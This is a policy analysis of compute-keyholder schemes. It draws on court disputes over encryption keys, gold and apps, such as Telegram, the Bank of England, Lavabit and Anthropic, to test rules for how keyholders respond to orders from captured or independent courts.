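Nobody has set up a compute keyholder scheme, so no keyholder has had to choose between a court order and its own judgment. The closest cases involve companies and banks that held something else a government wanted, such as encryption keys or gold, when a court had sided with the government. Whether these custodians could refuse depended mostly on where their staff and property were, and much less on whether the court was independent.

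### Telegram and the Russian security service

The messaging app Telegram encrypts ordinary chats between each phone and the company's servers, so the company holds the keys. In its "secret chats", only the two users' devices hold the keys.

On 12 July 2017 Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) ordered Telegram to supply whatever was needed to decrypt the messages of users suspected of terrorism-related activity. The order listed six phone numbers, cited six court decisions from two days earlier and gave the company a week to comply. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), Telegram answered that all six people used secret chats, so it could comply only by building in a weakness that would affect every user.

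A Moscow court fined the company that December. The Moscow Times' *Top Russian Court Rules in Favor of FSB Telegram Encryption Demands* puts the fine at $14,000. On 20 March 2018 Russia's Supreme Court rejected Telegram's challenge to the FSB's demands, and the media regulator, Roskomnadzor, gave the company 15 days to comply. *Telegram App Under The Gun In Russia After Supreme Court Ruling* reports that Telegram's co-founder, Pavel Durov, who was living abroad, refused. On 13 April another Moscow court ordered Roskomnadzor to block the app.

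The block didn't work well because Telegram kept moving to new internet addresses on rented servers. Roskomnadzor blocked millions of addresses, which disrupted many unrelated services. The agency lifted the ban in June 2020. The app was still working in Russia when the Strasbourg court ruled in February 2024. Russia began restricting calls on it in August 2025.

Under the plain rule, Telegram would have had to hand over the keys in March 2018. It could have raised one technical objection, that the Supreme Court case was about the FSB's general procedure for demanding keys, while the plain rule requires a ruling on each order. But lower courts had already punished the company for disobeying the July order, so a second Supreme Court ruling would probably also have gone against Telegram.

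Telegram also helped create the ruling against it, because its own lawsuit gave the Supreme Court the opportunity to approve the FSB's demands. A group of 35 users had challenged the order separately, but a Moscow court dismissed their case after ten days because the order supposedly didn't affect their rights. Such a dismissal doesn't count as approval under the plain rule.

It is less clear that the refusal was right, so the case is stronger evidence that a custodian can defy a country's highest court than that it should. The FSB was investigating terrorism suspects after the April 2017 bombing of the St Petersburg metro, which is a legitimate purpose, and it had court decisions for all six. The users' better argument was that the keys would also let the FSB read everyone else's messages without asking a judge.

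### What the Strasbourg court decided in Podchasov

One of the 35 users, Anton Podchasov, took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled on 13 February 2024 that Russia had violated his right to private life. Russian law made messaging companies store the contents of all messages for six months, let the security services access them remotely and required the companies to help decrypt them. The court found the decryption duty disproportionate because a company couldn't weaken the encryption of secret chats for six suspects without weakening it for everyone.

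That reasoning doesn't transfer easily to compute. A keyholder who unlocks a cluster for one job doesn't unlock it for every later job, so a government could say that its order is narrower than the FSB's. The ruling on decryption is also limited to secret chats. The judges left out ordinary chats, to which Telegram does hold the keys, because neither side had made arguments about them.

Russian security services needed a court's permission to read messages, but they didn't have to show it to the company, and the equipment the company had to install gave them direct access. The European Court of Human Rights called showing the permission to the company "an important safeguard against abuse". This supports having a custodian who checks for a court ruling before granting access. But the European Court also repeated an earlier finding that Russian courts didn't reliably limit surveillance to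 cases where it was necessary. A custodian who saw the permission would have known that a judge had approved the surveillance, but not whether the judge had examined it properly.

The judgment also came more than six and a half years after the FSB's order. Russia had stopped being a party to the Convention in September 2022, and the Strasbourg court awarded Podchasov no damages. If Telegram had obeyed the Supreme Court and waited for Strasbourg to correct the mistake, the FSB would have had the keys for almost six years.

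### Venezuela's gold at the Bank of England

The Bank of England stores gold for other countries' central banks, including 31 tonnes for Venezuela. In December 2018 the board of Venezuela's central bank, under President Nicolás Maduro, asked for the gold back, and the Bank of England refused, according to Holland's *Going for gold*. On 4 February 2019 the British government recognised Juan Guaidó, the president of the National Assembly, as Venezuela's interim president. Guaidó appointed a rival board, and each board claimed sole authority to give instructions about the gold.

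The Maduro Board sued the Bank in May 2020. The Bank asked the court whose instructions it should follow instead of trying to work out who governed Venezuela. Deutsche Bank, which owed Venezuela about $120 million from a separate gold contract, had the same problem and paid the money to court-appointed receivers.

Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal, whose judges had been chosen by Maduro's supporters, had declared the Maduro Board of the country's central bank valid and Guaidó's appointments void. Under the plain rule that custodians obey court-upheld orders, the Bank of England would have had to release the gold to the Maduro Board. Instead, English judges had to decide whether to recognise the Venezuelan judgments.

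The UK Supreme Court's *"Maduro Board" of the Central Bank of Venezuela v "Guaidó Board"* (2021) sets out the main reasoning. Under the "one voice" principle, British courts must accept the government's decision on whom to recognise as a foreign head of state. Britain had recognised Guaidó, so English courts could not treat Maduro as president for any purpose. The act of state doctrine also stops English courts from questioning what a foreign government does within its own territory, so it protected Guaidó's appointments.

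But the act of state doctrine doesn't cover the rulings of foreign courts, so the Venezuelan judgments might still have cancelled those appointments. The judges sent that question back to the High Court and instructed it not to recognise any judgment that depended on the view that Guaidó was not president.

In July 2022 Mrs Justice Cockerill refused to recognise the Venezuelan judgments. She had three grounds, according to Twenty Essex, the barristers' chambers whose members represented the Guaidó Board. First, Guaidó's side had not been a party to the Venezuelan cases, and no existing rule of English law allowed the judgments to bind it. Second, the judgments conflicted with Britain's recognition of Guaidó. Third, the Venezuelan judges had given Guaidó's side no notice and no chance to speak, which was a flagrant breach of the right to a fair trial.

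The evidence on the last point was strong. Brewer-Carías (2022) explains in *Comentarios sobre la sentencia de la High Court of Justice* that the Tribunal issued the judgments in a case file opened in 2017 over the Assembly's choice of leaders that year. Venezuelan law required someone to bring a new case and the Tribunal to notify Guaidó and his appointees, but the Tribunal acted on its own initiative and without notice. The Maduro Board's expert argued that notice would have made no difference because the Tribunal would have ignored Guaidó's side. Cockerill found this bizarre and treated it as evidence that Guaidó's side had no remedy in Venezuela.

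But Cockerill didn't find that the Tribunal was captured. Teo writes in *Foreign Act of State* that Guaidó and the Assembly had disregarded its rulings because they regarded the judges as corrupt supporters of Maduro. The Guaidó Board relied on reports by international organisations and called no expert on the Tribunal's independence. Cockerill held that the reports didn't prove that the Tribunal had been corrupt or lacked independence between 2016 and 2020. She also didn't need to settle the matter, because the Guaidó Board had already won on other grounds. A university or data-centre company would probably find it at least as hard to prove that a less notorious court was captured.

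The Court of Appeal upheld the result in June 2023 on the one voice principle alone. By then Britain had stopped recognising Guaidó, because the opposition's own Assembly had abolished his post with effect from 5 January 2023. The Maduro Board argued that the principle therefore no longer applied. *What Venezuelan Gold Fight Means For UK One Voice Doctrine* (Claypoole, Devendra and Taylor, 2023) explains that the judges based their answer on whom Britain recognised when Guaidó made the appointments. The judges also held that an English court must refuse to recognise a foreign judgment even if it only assumes that Guaidó was not president.

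The English courts thus kept the gold from a government backed by a captured court, but their main reason was that Britain did not recognise Maduro as president, not that the court was captured. If Britain had recognised him, the same two doctrines would have protected his appointments and the gold would probably have gone to his board. Prager (2023), in *Should the Judgments of the Venezuelan Supreme Tribunal of Justice be Recognised*, calls the facts highly unusual. Few keyholders could expect a foreign ministry to have already rejected their president.

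The fair-trial ground is more useful to a keyholder because it depends on facts that are easy to check, such as whether the court told the people affected about the case. But judges also approve legitimate surveillance orders without warning the suspects, and a captured court can avoid the objection by holding a hearing before it reaches the decision its patrons want.

### The gold in 2026

Guaidó's side won in 2022 and 2023 but never got the gold. The day after Cockerill's ruling, Brewer-Carías, who had given expert evidence for the Guaidó Board, wrote that the ruling gave that board control. Fountain Court Chambers' *Permission to appeal granted and relief denied in Venezuela gold dispute* (2022) reports that Cockerill later refused to make the declarations the board wanted and gave the Maduro Board permission to appeal. After the appeal, the case returned to the High Court.

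All 31 tonnes are still in London. On 28 October 2026, Venezuela's acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, demanded the gold's return and accused the Bank of theft (Jamaica Observer, *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold*, 2026). When a British minister visited Caracas in December, the embassy repeated that the Bank could not act until British courts issued a new order establishing who has authority over the gold. MercoPress' *Venezuela presses London over gold held at the Bank of England* (2026) adds that the opposition's 2015 Assembly and the rival Assembly that later replaced it have agreed to seek the gold's release to help victims of the June earthquakes.

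If the British government doesn't say whom it recognises, the court may have to decide. Claypoole and colleagues expect it to consider whether a government is constitutional, how firmly it controls the country, whether Britain deals with it and, in marginal cases, how many other states recognise it. Rodríguez seems to do well on control and on dealings with Britain. None of the four factors directly concerns the independence of a country's courts, so a government could satisfy most of them while controlling its judges.

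The Bank's caution has cost Venezuela fairly little money. Martinez (2026), in *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London*, estimates that the gold is now worth about $4 billion, roughly twice the figure the court used in 2022. But Venezuelans had to do without the money during the pandemic and after the earthquakes. Waiting would do far more damage with compute, because chips become outdated within a few years and nobody can recover the hours a cluster spends idle. If a keyholder had copied the Bank and frozen a cluster from 2019 to 2026, the chips would have been obsolete by the end.

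### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has been in a dispute with the US government. No court has ordered it to hand over a model or a computing cluster, and the courts involved are independent. But the case shows how a state can pressure an AI company without seizing anything, and how independent judges can disagree about whether such pressure is lawful.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep defence work away from suppliers that could endanger national security. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to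 one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

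The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since the courts applied different laws, but a keyholder would find them hard to act on. The plain rule requires a final ruling from the highest competent court, and neither result came from the US Supreme Court. A keyholder would have to wait, even though the government could enforce one of its designations in the meantime.

The appeals court's reasoning is more worrying for a keyholder scheme than the split itself. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A veto also lets a keyholder interfere, by design, with a system the government wants to use. A government might therefore persuade honest judges that a company with a veto over a military cluster is a danger, and then exclude it from public contracts until it gives up the veto. This would put little pressure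 on a university with no public contracts, but a data-centre company might depend on them.

The ruling is not a sign of capture either. Judges usually give the executive wide discretion on national security, one of the three judges dissented, and the government lost the parallel case in California. A keyholder who became suspicious whenever a court sided with the government on security would end up distrusting nearly every court.

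### What technology companies already require

Many technology companies already follow something close to a court-approval rule. The best-known standard comes from the Global Network Initiative, which Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded in 2008 with human rights groups, investors and academics. The initiative grew partly out of anger at Yahoo for giving the Chinese authorities information about the journalist Shi Tao. A Chinese court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2005.

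The initiative asks its members to make governments follow established domestic legal procedures before a company restricts speech or hands over personal data. Members should ask for written demands that include the legal basis and the name of the responsible official, and should interpret those demands narrowly. If a demand appears to break domestic law or international human rights standards, they should consider challenging it in court or seeking help from other authorities and human rights bodies.

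This works well against an official who has skipped a legal step, but much less well when the government controls the courts, because an order from a captured court has followed the established domestic procedure. The initiative's principles include independent legal institutions in their definition of the rule of law, but contain no test for whether a particular court is independent. Under these principles, companies should comply with applicable law and, where it conflicts with human rights, respect those rights as far as possible. The guidelines also allow a company to weigh factors such as cost and the chance of success when deciding which demands to challenge. That chance is low at a captured court, so a company could follow the guidelines and still decide not to sue.

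Some companies' policies set further conditions, so a foreign court's order doesn't settle the matter as it would under the plain rule. Google says that it gives data to governments outside the United States only if doing so is consistent with American law, the requesting country's law, the Global Network Initiative's principles and Google's own policies. Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, also requires foreign requests to meet internationally recognised standards. These policies leave a company free to refuse a captured court, but they include no test for recognising one, and they work best when the data and the people who control it are in another country.

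Companies therefore deal with unreliable courts mainly by choosing where to keep data and keys. The initiative's guidelines ask members to assess the risks of collecting and storing personal data in each country. In 2018, however, Apple moved the encryption keys for Chinese users' iCloud accounts to China to comply with Chinese law. Reuters reported at the time that the Chinese authorities would no longer have to go through American courts to get the data and could use their own legal system instead. The move changed which country's judges could order Apple to use the keys.

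### Location, assets and staff within reach of arrest

Telegram could defy the Russian Supreme Court because Durov and the company's servers were outside Russia. The $14,000 fine was trivial, and the only serious threat was that Russia would block the app. The Bank of England faced even less risk because both it and the gold were in London, where Venezuela could not enforce its Tribunal's judgments.

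A custodian inside the country has far less room to resist a court order. In 2013 the FBI wanted the private key that protected all traffic to Lavabit, a small American email service. A federal judge ordered the founder, Ladar Levison, to supply it, and he handed over a printout in type too small to use. The judge then fined him $5,000 a day. Levison surrendered the key within days and shut the service down. American courts are independent, but a captured court has much the same power to punish contempt.

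Local staff make a foreign company vulnerable, even one with far more money and far better lawyers than Telegram. In June 2021 a Moscow court banned the organisations of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny as extremist. The Russian authorities then demanded that Apple and Google, which both had employees in Moscow, remove an app that told his supporters which candidates had the best chance of beating the ruling party. Both companies removed it on 17 September, as voting in the parliamentary election began. The Washington Post later reported that Russian agents had gone to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and threatened her with prison.

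The removal of Navalny's app comes closest of all these cases to a false release. A court ruling backed the demand, the demand helped a government keep power by weakening its opponents in an election, and the custodians gave in. They might have given in without the ruling, since the threat of prison was probably enough, but the ruling allowed the authorities to present the demand as ordinary law enforcement.

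| Custodian | What the state wanted | Staff and assets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram, 2018 | Decryption keys | Leadership and servers abroad | Refused, and the block largely failed |
| Bank of England, from 2018 | Gold | Bank and gold in London | Still holds the gold |
| Lavabit, 2013 | Encryption key | Founder and servers in the country | Gave up the key and closed |
| Apple and Google, 2021 | Removal of an opposition app | Companies abroad, some staff in Russia | Removed the app |
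| Anthropic, 2026 | Use of its model without restrictions | Company in the country | Fighting the designation in court |

The table can't show how often custodians give in, because these are famous cases and companies that comply quietly rarely make the news. But it suggests that a custodian's resolve matters less than what the state can reach, since Levison was at least as stubborn as Durov.

Staying out of a country's reach protects a custodian from good courts as well as bad ones. In August 2024 French police arrested Durov at an airport near Paris. The preliminary charges included refusing to give the authorities information they needed for lawful investigations. The next month, Telegram announced that it would disclose the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules if it received valid legal requests. Durov had held out against Russia from abroad, but France got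 concessions within weeks of arresting him. In 2016 police in Brazil, which had independent courts, jailed a Facebook executive for a night because WhatsApp hadn't produced messages that a judge wanted. WhatsApp said it had no way to read them.

Compute differs from all these cases in its location. Telegram's servers and Venezuela's gold were abroad, as were their custodians, but a national cluster is usually inside the country whose government wants to use it. Moving some of the keys abroad protects them from the local police, but the police can still enter the building. Stopping the government from using the cluster then depends on the lock in the chips, which Ansari considers too weak at present to keep a state out.

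In the 3-of-5 scheme, the three keyholders placed out of reach could have no subsidiary or employees in the country and no large contracts with its government. This would rule out many of the best-qualified organisations, such as a global cloud company or an auditing firm with an office in every capital.

The foreign keyholders would also be subject to their own governments and courts. In 2019 Britain and the United States recognised Guaidó, while Russia and China supported Maduro. A keyholder in London would probably have refused an order from Maduro that year, and one in Moscow would probably have obeyed it, without either having to ask whether Venezuela's judges were independent.

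## Amended versions of the rule tested against the three countries

Under the plain rule, a government that captures one court gets every approval it needs. Five changes to the rule would make capture less useful while keeping a role for judges:

- Own-judgment version: keyholders refuse any order the court has not upheld, and may also refuse an upheld order that they think is illegitimate.
- Undisputed-judges version: a ruling counts only if the government and the opposition both accept that every judge who made it took office lawfully.
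- Two-court version: an ordinary court must uphold the order as well as the highest court.
- Outside-court version: a foreign or international court must recognise the ruling before keyholders act on it.
- Default version: keyholders follow the plain rule, but always refuse if there is no ruling or if two rival bodies both claim to be the court.

### Ten orders at five moments

This section tests each version of the rule against an illegitimate order and a legitimate one at five moments. Nobody has published such a test, so the verdicts come from this analysis.

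The test assumes that every order states its true purpose, that keyholders follow their version of the rule, and that the lock on the chips holds. It also assumes that judges installed by a government uphold any of its orders they have the power to review. That may be unfair to the judges who took over Poland's Tribunal in October 2026, but a safeguard has to work even if they turn out to be loyal to the government that installed them. "Undecidable" means that a version gives no answer, or different answers under two reasonable readings.

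| Illegitimate order | Plain rule | Own judgment | Undisputed judges | Two courts | Outside court | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland 2018: read opposition politicians' messages | False release | Correct | False release | Correct | Correct | False release |
| Poland, November 2026: the same | Undecidable | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Hungary 2013: produce propaganda for Fidesz | Undecidable | Correct | Undecidable | Undecidable | Correct | Undecidable |
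| Hungary, August 2026: read opposition messages, under a constitutional amendment | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Venezuela, 29 March 2017: find supporters of the Assembly's resolution | False release | Correct | Correct | False release | Correct | False release |

| Legitimate order | Plain rule | Own judgment | Undisputed judges | Two courts | Outside court | Default |
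|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland 2018: find intruders in the electricity grid | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | False refusal | Correct |
| Poland, November 2026: the same | Undecidable | Undecidable | False refusal | Undecidable | False refusal | False refusal |
| Hungary 2013: model how a bank failure would affect the budget | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | False refusal | Undecidable |
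| Hungary, August 2026: trace public money hidden abroad, under a constitutional amendment | False refusal | False refusal | False refusal | False refusal | False refusal | False refusal |
| Venezuela, 29 March 2017: plan food and medicine deliveries for the Assembly | False refusal | False refusal | False refusal | False refusal | False refusal | False refusal |

Each of the five changes stops at least one illegitimate order that the plain rule might let through. None releases a legitimate order that the plain rule would block, because the changes only add reasons to refuse. The outside-court version refuses all ten orders, so its perfect record in the first table is little evidence that it can tell legitimate orders from illegitimate ones.

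### When keyholders use their own judgment

The own-judgment version also gets every illegitimate order right, but only because the orders state their true purpose. Poland's government could have described its surveillance as counter-intelligence. In Venezuela, the judges had just called the deputies' conduct treason, so the intelligence service could have asked for help with a treason inquiry. Keyholders who believed these descriptions would have unlocked both clusters.

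Even if a captured court upholds every order, a scheme that requires approval from three of five keyholders lets through fewer than 1 percent of illegitimate orders when each keyholder independently approves one in ten of them by mistake. If a good cover story raises each keyholder's error rate to six in ten, 68 percent get through. If suspicious keyholders each refuse three in ten legitimate orders, the scheme blocks 16 percent of those orders.

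### Which judges count

The undisputed-judges version fails in Poland in 2018 because Julia Przyłębska chose the panels. She could have given the surveillance case to five judges whom the Sejm had elected to properly vacant seats. This assessment is open to dispute because her own appointment as president of the Tribunal was flawed. If that flaw tainted every panel she chose, keyholders would have been right to refuse the surveillance order, but they would also have wrongly refused the grid order.

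In November 2026, both sides accepted the same seven Polish judges, three of whom were new. The other four rejected the takeover. A five-judge panel of accepted judges would have needed at least two of those four, and they were unlikely to sit under Anna Korwin-Piotrowska. Keyholders would therefore have had no valid ruling and would have refused both orders. But if the law allowed panels of three for compute cases, the three new judges could have approved the orders. A government could defeat this version of the rule by reducing the size of panels, without making more appointments.

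The opposition could also abuse this version of the rule, because anyone who wants to keep a cluster locked only has to dispute a judge's appointment. President Nawrocki could create such a dispute by refusing to hear a judge's oath.

In Hungary nobody doubted who the judges were, so this version gives the same results as the plain rule. The 2013 orders are undecidable because keyholders could treat either the Constitutional Court or the Kúria as the highest competent court. Naming the court when the scheme is set up would remove the ambiguity but wouldn't make the result good. Keyholders would refuse both orders if the scheme named the Constitutional Court, which couldn't review the tax law, and obey both if it named the Kúria.

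In August 2026 the order was part of the constitution, so the Kúria would have had no separate act to review. The Constitutional Court's dismissal would have left the cluster locked under every version of the rule.

### Adding a second court in the same country

The two-court version works best while a takeover is incomplete. In 2018 Law and Justice had only just changed how Poland chose the council that nominates ordinary judges, so most of those judges did not owe their posts to the party. An ordinary judge would probably have rejected an order to spy on the opposition. In Hungary, an ordinary court would have had to apply the tax law as written. In Venezuela, the Constitutional Chamber described ruling 156 as binding on everyone, and a lower court would have been unlikely to defy it.

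Events in Poland in November 2026 showed how a second court can add to the confusion. Święczkowski and his deputy, Sochański, appealed to the Supreme Court against their suspension from the Tribunal. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Święczkowski wróci na stanowisko prezesa TK?* (2026), the Supreme Court first decided that it was the wrong court and passed the case to the Tribunal, whose leadership was in dispute. Four days later, on 10 November, it reversed itself and annulled the suspensions. Michał Laskowski, another Supreme Court judge, said it had no legal basis for this and that a supreme hunting court could just as well have issued the order. Korwin-Piotrowska said the decision had no effect on the Tribunal.

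Under the two-court version, a keyholder could still have refused the surveillance order if an ordinary court had rejected it, whichever group of judges was the real Tribunal. The keyholder still couldn't tell whether to obey the grid order, because an ordinary court's approval wouldn't settle which group was the real Tribunal.

### Asking a court abroad

The verdicts for the outside-court version in Poland in November 2026 depend on what counts as recognition. Euronews' *EU Commission* (2026) reports that the European Commission said Poland's parliament had the right to appoint the judges. In early October, the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, had suggested a way to swear them in without the president, according to *Відлуння судової реформи* (2026) in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес. Neither body is a court, but if keyholders treated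 such support as recognition, they would release the cluster for the surveillance order as well as the grid order, even though nobody abroad had examined either order.

A national court can also keep a dispute from reaching an outside court. In August 2026 Fidesz asked Hungary's Constitutional Court to refer the party's challenge to the EU Court. Zoltai reports that the judges refused because they saw no need to interpret the EU's rule-of-law standards.

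A foreign panel might get most of these orders right if keyholders could approach it directly and it had to answer within days. But a government would have to agree to the panel before it had a reason to fear it, and the panel would need access to secret evidence.

### Silence and rival courts

The default version could have keyholders release compute, rather than refuse it, whenever there is no ruling or two bodies claim to be the court. The legitimate orders in Poland in November 2026 and Hungary in August 2026 would then go through, but so would both illegitimate ones.

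Releasing by default would also reward a government for stopping the court from ruling, which isn't hard where a few absences break the quorum, as in Hungary. In Rzeczpospolita's *Rok 2026 bez wyroków TK ze skarg konstytucyjnych* (2026), Korwin-Piotrowska writes that Poland's Tribunal had not decided any citizen's constitutional complaint that year. She blames Święczkowski and is hardly neutral, but it is easier to verify that a court has issued no judgment than to show that a judgment was biased.

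If keyholders refuse orders by default when the court does not rule, judges loyal to a defeated government could lock its successor out of the cluster by not turning up.

Aarne and Petrie consider a baseline set of rules as a fallback when states can't agree on new ones. Keyholders could similarly agree in advance on a short list of defensive uses, each with a limit on compute, that could continue during a deadlock. This would allow the Polish grid order. It might also allow a surveillance programme that a government had labelled as defence, though a tight limit would reduce the damage.

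### Five keyholders in three countries

Suppose a cluster is in a country with a captured court, and any three of its five keyholders can release it. The data-centre company and the regulator hold two of the keys and are in that same country. An auditor and a university in a second country hold two more, and a public body in a third country holds the last.

The two keyholders inside the country sign any order the captured court upholds, either because they follow the rule or because they fear arrest, but the government still needs one more signature.

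If the three keyholders abroad follow the plain rule, they all sign. If they judge for themselves, and each wrongly approves one illegitimate order in ten, the chance that at least one signs is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. Requiring four signatures would reduce the government's chance of getting enough signatures from 27 percent to 2.8 percent, because two keyholders abroad would have to make a mistake.

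The higher threshold becomes a problem when a captured court stays in place after the government that captured it loses power, then strikes down a new government's legitimate order. The two keyholders at home then refuse to sign, which blocks the order if four must sign. If three must sign, the order could still go through, but only if all the keyholders abroad ignored the court and signed. They couldn't do this under the own-judgment version, which still requires the court's approval.

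The last row of the table assumes that they do ignore the court. Each keyholder abroad wrongly refuses one legitimate order in ten.

| Order and ruling | Three signatures needed | Four signatures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Illegitimate order, upheld | 27% released | 2.8% released |
| Legitimate order, upheld | 0.1% blocked | 2.8% blocked |
| Legitimate order, struck down | 27% blocked | 100% blocked |

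With a threshold of three, the keyholders abroad could also cut off the two at home. They have enough points to move the private key to a new parabola, using a standard procedure that never assembles the key. They would then give points on the new curve to replacement keyholders and destroy their own old points. The two keyholders at home would have points on a curve that nobody else uses, and the chips would work as before because the public key wouldn't change. This would be a strong defence against a captured court, but it would also allow three foreign organisations to shut an elected government out of a cluster on its own territory.

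### Keyholders as judges of the judges

An elected government could fairly object that any test of a court's independence puts keyholders in the position of judging the judges. Nobody chose an auditor or a university for that job, and their answers would probably follow their politics. Joński finds that, across 370 districts, the results of Poland's 2025 presidential runoff correlate with those of the 1997 referendum on the constitution. Lech Morawski, a constitutional scholar whom Law and Justice put on the Tribunal in 2015, described the dispute as one between "republican" and "liberal" ways of reading the constitution. Keyholders who disagree about how to read it are unlikely to agree on which judges to recognize, however carefully they study the record.

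The objection is stronger because in 2026 the governments that came to power promising to restore the courts looked much like the governments that had captured those courts. *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski 2026) presents the Hungarian elections of 2022 and 2026 as mirror images, with the winner each time getting 54 percent of the vote and at least two-thirds of the seats. Sadurski adds that Magyar has chosen to use Fidesz's supermajority powers against Fidesz.

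The Croatian broadcaster HRT's *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda* (2026) reports that critics compared the rushed election of Tisza's first constitutional judge to Orbán's methods. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) warned that the plans to remove Hungary's president and the head of its Constitutional Court lacked due process safeguards. Even correct procedure doesn't settle whether such a removal is a repair or a purge. For example, Euronews' *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026) reports that Tamás Sulyok signed the amendment that ended his presidency.

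Tusk's government in Poland had planned to make politicians wait before they could join the Tribunal, according to Review of Democracy. Law and Justice had moved Krystyna Pawłowicz and Stanisław Piotrowicz to the Tribunal straight from the Sejm in 2019. But after the reform failed, Tusk's majority elected Maciej Berek, who had recently been a minister. Szczerbiak reports that the government defended the choice by saying Berek had been more an expert than a politician. A keyholder who applied the waiting period evenly would reject all three judges.

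Keyholders also face this choice under the plain rule, which is the best reply to the objection. In Poland in November 2026, they would have had to decide which judges made up the Tribunal before they could obey it. Since they may have to assess the judges anyway, they could at least agree on a test in advance, base it on public facts and apply it to every government. Their power would also be narrower than a judge's, because they could keep the cluster locked but couldn't order anyone to do anything.

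Under one such test, keyholders would disregard a court's approvals for three years after the governing side changed how judges are chosen or removed, or filled seats in a way the opposition called unlawful. Anyone could apply it using newspapers and the official journal. It would have stopped keyholders from relying on the court at all five moments, including the two in 2026. Tisza's government would have had to wait until July 2029 to use a cluster to trace stolen public money. The test is fair in that it treats both sides alike, but it would restrict a government repairing a court as much as one capturing it.

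Keyholders could try to make that distinction by asking whether a government had exposed itself to more review or less. This test works fairly well in Hungary, where Fidesz stopped the Constitutional Court from reviewing most budget and tax laws and Tisza restored that review. In Poland the evidence would have come too late, because the new judges adopted alphabetical assignment of cases only after the takeover. In Venezuela the test would have given the wrong answer, since the Constitutional Chamber had gained power but was using it against the elected Assembly.

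Expert opinion might not help either. In the dispute over the Polish takeover, Safjan and colleagues supported the new judges, while the head of the national bar council supported Święczkowski's claim. Keyholders would have had to choose between experts instead of between judges.

The reply fails when a capture and a repair follow the same steps and differ only in purpose. Ildikó Marosi, a Hungarian constitutional judge, agreed in August 2026 that the court couldn't review the amendment's content. She also wrote, according to Zoltai, that the real limit on a two-thirds majority is constitutional culture, not legal rules alone. Keyholders face the same difficulty. They must either judge a government's motives, which is the danger described in the objection, or sometimes refuse a government that is honestly restoring the court.

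### When the state can take the machines

A "correct" verdict in the first table means only that keyholders would refuse the order. In Poland in 2018 and Venezuela in 2017, they would have defied the highest court by refusing, and the police could have arrested them for it.

The police may also decide which rulings take effect. Aleksander Stępkowski, a Polish Supreme Court judge, thought Święczkowski and Sochański should be able to return to the Tribunal after the ruling of 10 November, but doubted that the police would let them in. He told Rzeczpospolita that Poland was governed by the people who gave the police their orders, not by the law. He was speaking for one side of the dispute, but a keyholder whose refusal depended on police restraint would also have depended on whoever gave the police their orders.

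Weak locks cancel much of the benefit of a better rule. In the example with five keyholders, suppose the government can get around a refusal half the time, by breaking the lock or threatening people. If three signatures are needed, this raises its chance of using the cluster for an illegitimate order from 27 to 64 percent. If four are needed, the chance rises from 2.8 to 51 percent. Requiring four signatures instead of three therefore reduces the risk by about nine-tenths if refusals always hold, but only by about a fifth if the government can get around half of them.

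Aarne and Petrie list several ways a state could defeat the hardware. It could compromise the factory, or it could tamper with the chips, either in place or after moving them to a secret data centre. One proposed defence is to give each device two security processors, designed and made by rival blocs, and have the device lock itself if their outputs differ. The processors' enclosures could also be nested, each built by a different bloc. This would make it harder for any one government to build in a backdoor. It would be less useful against a government that holds the building and can spend months attacking the chips openly.

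Even if the chips resisted every attack, the government could still pressure the keyholders. Three signatures are needed and two keyholders are in the country, so it would have to frighten only one organisation abroad into signing.
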